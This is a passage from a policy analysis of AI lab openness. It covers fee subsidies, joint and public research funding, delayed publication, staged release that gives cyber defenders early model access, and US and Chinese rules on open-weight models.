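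Xu and colleagues find that government subsidies covering part of each customer's fee, meant to spread the benefits of AI, can also backfire. The developer still receives the whole fee, and customers use the model more, which makes a high fee more profitable.

Their example has a low fee of 0.8, a high fee of 2.5 and a subsidy of 0.5 for each unit of use. At k = 0.185, the developer charges the low fee without the subsidy. With the subsidy, it switches to the high fee and cuts its openness from 0.64 to 0.38. The customer pays 2.0 after the subsidy instead of 0.8. Welfare falls from 77.6 to 69.1, even before deducting the 5.1 the government spends.

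This reversal happens only when k is between about 0.180 and 0.187. When k is between 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy leads the developer to open fully, and both developers, the customer and users all gain, not counting the cost to taxpayers. At other values of k, the developer keeps its strategy and the customer uses the model more. A government can detect the reversal by comparing what customers pay before and after the subsidy. Capping the fee might not be enough, because the developer could respond by becoming less open.

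### Joint and public research

Some research could be shared from the start, before any lab has a secret to give up. In the two-firm model described earlier, firms that shared all their findings did nearly three times as much research when they chose their effort jointly than when each chose alone.

Labs in a pure race would have less reason to contribute to joint funding, because equal gains leave every lead unchanged. Joint funding works only if labs also value a larger market or a government pays most of the cost. It probably suits safety tests and shared infrastructure best, since labs can agree on those without revealing what makes their own models better.

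Labs that join the project may still keep their most valuable work out of it. Full publication has the same weakness in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. If members' products improve mainly through methods missing from the joint results, the labs aren't sharing their most valuable work. Rising prices would be a sign of a different failure, that labs cooperating on research have also begun to cooperate on sales.

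Public research doesn't need the leader's consent. Suppose a government laboratory publishes a method that is worth 5 points each to the follower and the laggard but only 1 to the leader, which had already discovered most of it. Total progress rises by 11, and the leader's lead over each of them shrinks by 4. The drawback is that the public pays to rediscover what the leader already knew.

Computing power is the main practical limit. The EU's AI Factories initiative gives developers access to supercomputers, and Japan subsidised computing resources for AI development in 2024. Such programmes affect total progress only if the research they support couldn't have happened otherwise and its results become public. The crowding-out argument is also a reason to fund methods, data and tests before free products that compete with commercial ones. If private labs cut similar research after a public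 programme begins, evaluators should subtract that loss from the programme's results.

### Delaying publication

A lab that won't publish a result now may agree to publish it later. In the programming contest described earlier, sharing after a week kept nearly all the participants and still improved the best result.

But a delay changes the leader's decision only if it reduces the follower's gain by a larger proportion than the leader's. If waiting a year halved every gain in the three-lab example, the leader would gain 2 and the follower 4, so the leader would still refuse. Suppose instead that the leader's gain fell only to 3, because its reputation and the help it gets with bugs last longer, while the follower's gain fell to 3 and the laggard's to 9. The leader would then be willing to publish, and society would gain 15 points compared with permanent secrecy, though 12 fewer than the 27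 from immediate release.

A delay rule produces very little progress if the results are obsolete by the time they appear. Evaluators could check how many outsiders build on the delayed papers, and whether rivals had found the same methods before the papers came out.

### Giving defenders a model first

A staged release lets some people use a model before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a lab whose new model can help defenders repair software and help attackers break into it. The lab can release the model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders for a chosen period before the public gets it.

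Defenders have more to do than attackers. They must find a flaw, then build, test and distribute a patch, whereas an attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. The paper estimates each side's weekly chance of completing each of these tasks with different models. From its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, we can calculate the average time each side needs for a single flaw. (This leaves out attackers who work backwards from a finished patch.)

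| Who has the new model | Weeks until an attack is ready | Weeks until a patch is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Everyone | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only defenders | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Releasing the new model to everyone speeds up both attackers and defenders, but it increases the attackers' head start. If only defenders have the model, they usually finish first. A patch still takes about nine weeks to reach all users, so the defenders' advantage must last well beyond the day the patch is ready.

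With two flaws to repair, the best period of exclusive access in the model is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. Consistent with the argument for exclusive access, Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the AI model's public release.

The evidence for early access is much better than the evidence for a 24-week period. The chances of success come from five simulated experts, all run on the same AI model, and public data can't establish how much the lab loses from a delay. Landolt and colleagues drew other values from the range of expert estimates, and early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which new model was being released. But with one flaw instead of two, the best period fell to 12 weeks.

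The model also assumes that the lab counts harm to defenders in full when it chooses the period. A real lab may give that harm less weight, and the paper acknowledges that it could then end the period too early. A regulator could set a minimum period or compensate the lab for waiting. But the model leaves out everyone else who would benefit from the new system, including scientists, and counting them would favour a shorter period.

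Early access protects people only while attackers can't get a similar model elsewhere. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises this objection by asking whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only makes some people look for it elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which would leave just enough time for a 24-week early-access period, but a three-month lag would be too short. The policy is failing if attackers begin using equally capable models while defenders are still waiting for access or installing patches.

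### American and Chinese rules on open release

The United States has begun to use staged release for closed models. In June 2026, under government pressure, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to organisations that officials had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default.

A framework that the White House showed to companies in August excludes American open-weight models. Xinhua (2026), in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models"), reports that only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities are subject to voluntary testing before release, though open models might face review later if they make a large advance. The government still hadn't published the framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*,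 notes that it was unclear which models the framework covered. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the testing is voluntary in name only.

Unlike the EU's exemption, this one could influence a leader. If testing and a restricted launch reduced the lead of the leader in the example by 5 points, it would do better to publish its weights and lose 4. Total progress would rise, but the incentive would be strongest for models with dangerous capabilities, and the lab couldn't take the weights back. The possibility of a later review and the secrecy of the rules both weaken this incentive.

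The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models need different kinds of oversight. Monitoring after release does have to differ, since a lab can't supervise copies of an open model on other people's computers. But that makes testing before release more important for open models, because it is the last chance to prevent harm. The exemption also has little to do with foreign competition. The framework relies on cooperation from American companies, and a consultant told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models.

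China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI instead regulate services offered to the public in mainland China, and exclude research and development that isn't offered to the public there. They don't create a separate category for open weights. A company that runs a public chatbot on someone else's open model therefore has obligations under the measures, but it is less clear what a lab that only publishes the weights must do. The measures do little to reward or punish openness itself, so they probably explain little of why Chinese labs publish.

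### Matching the instrument to the cause

The table covers the two parts of the private-social gap, which are the gains to others that a lab isn't paid for and the loss of the lab's lead. It also covers related reasons a lab's choice may differ from the social best.

| Cause | Instrument | When it works | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others gain without paying, and publishing is costly | Payment for releases that outsiders use | The payment exceeds the lab's loss | Labs that were already open collect most of the money |
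| Opening reduces the lab's lead | Delayed publication | Rivals' gains shrink faster than the lab's own | The results are obsolete when they appear |
| Opening reduces the lab's lead, and delay isn't enough | A mandate for all labs | Research effort holds up and customers can switch models | Fees rise while adaptation or research falls |
| Outsiders offer the lab too little in return | Grants to improve what it releases | The improvements help that lab most | Rivals gain just as much from them |
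| Labs can't recover the cost of shared research | Joint or public funding | The work wouldn't happen otherwise | Labs cut similar work or keep their best results outside |
| The lab doesn't bear the full harm from misuse | Early access for defenders | Attackers lack a similar model | Attacks increase before patches reach users |
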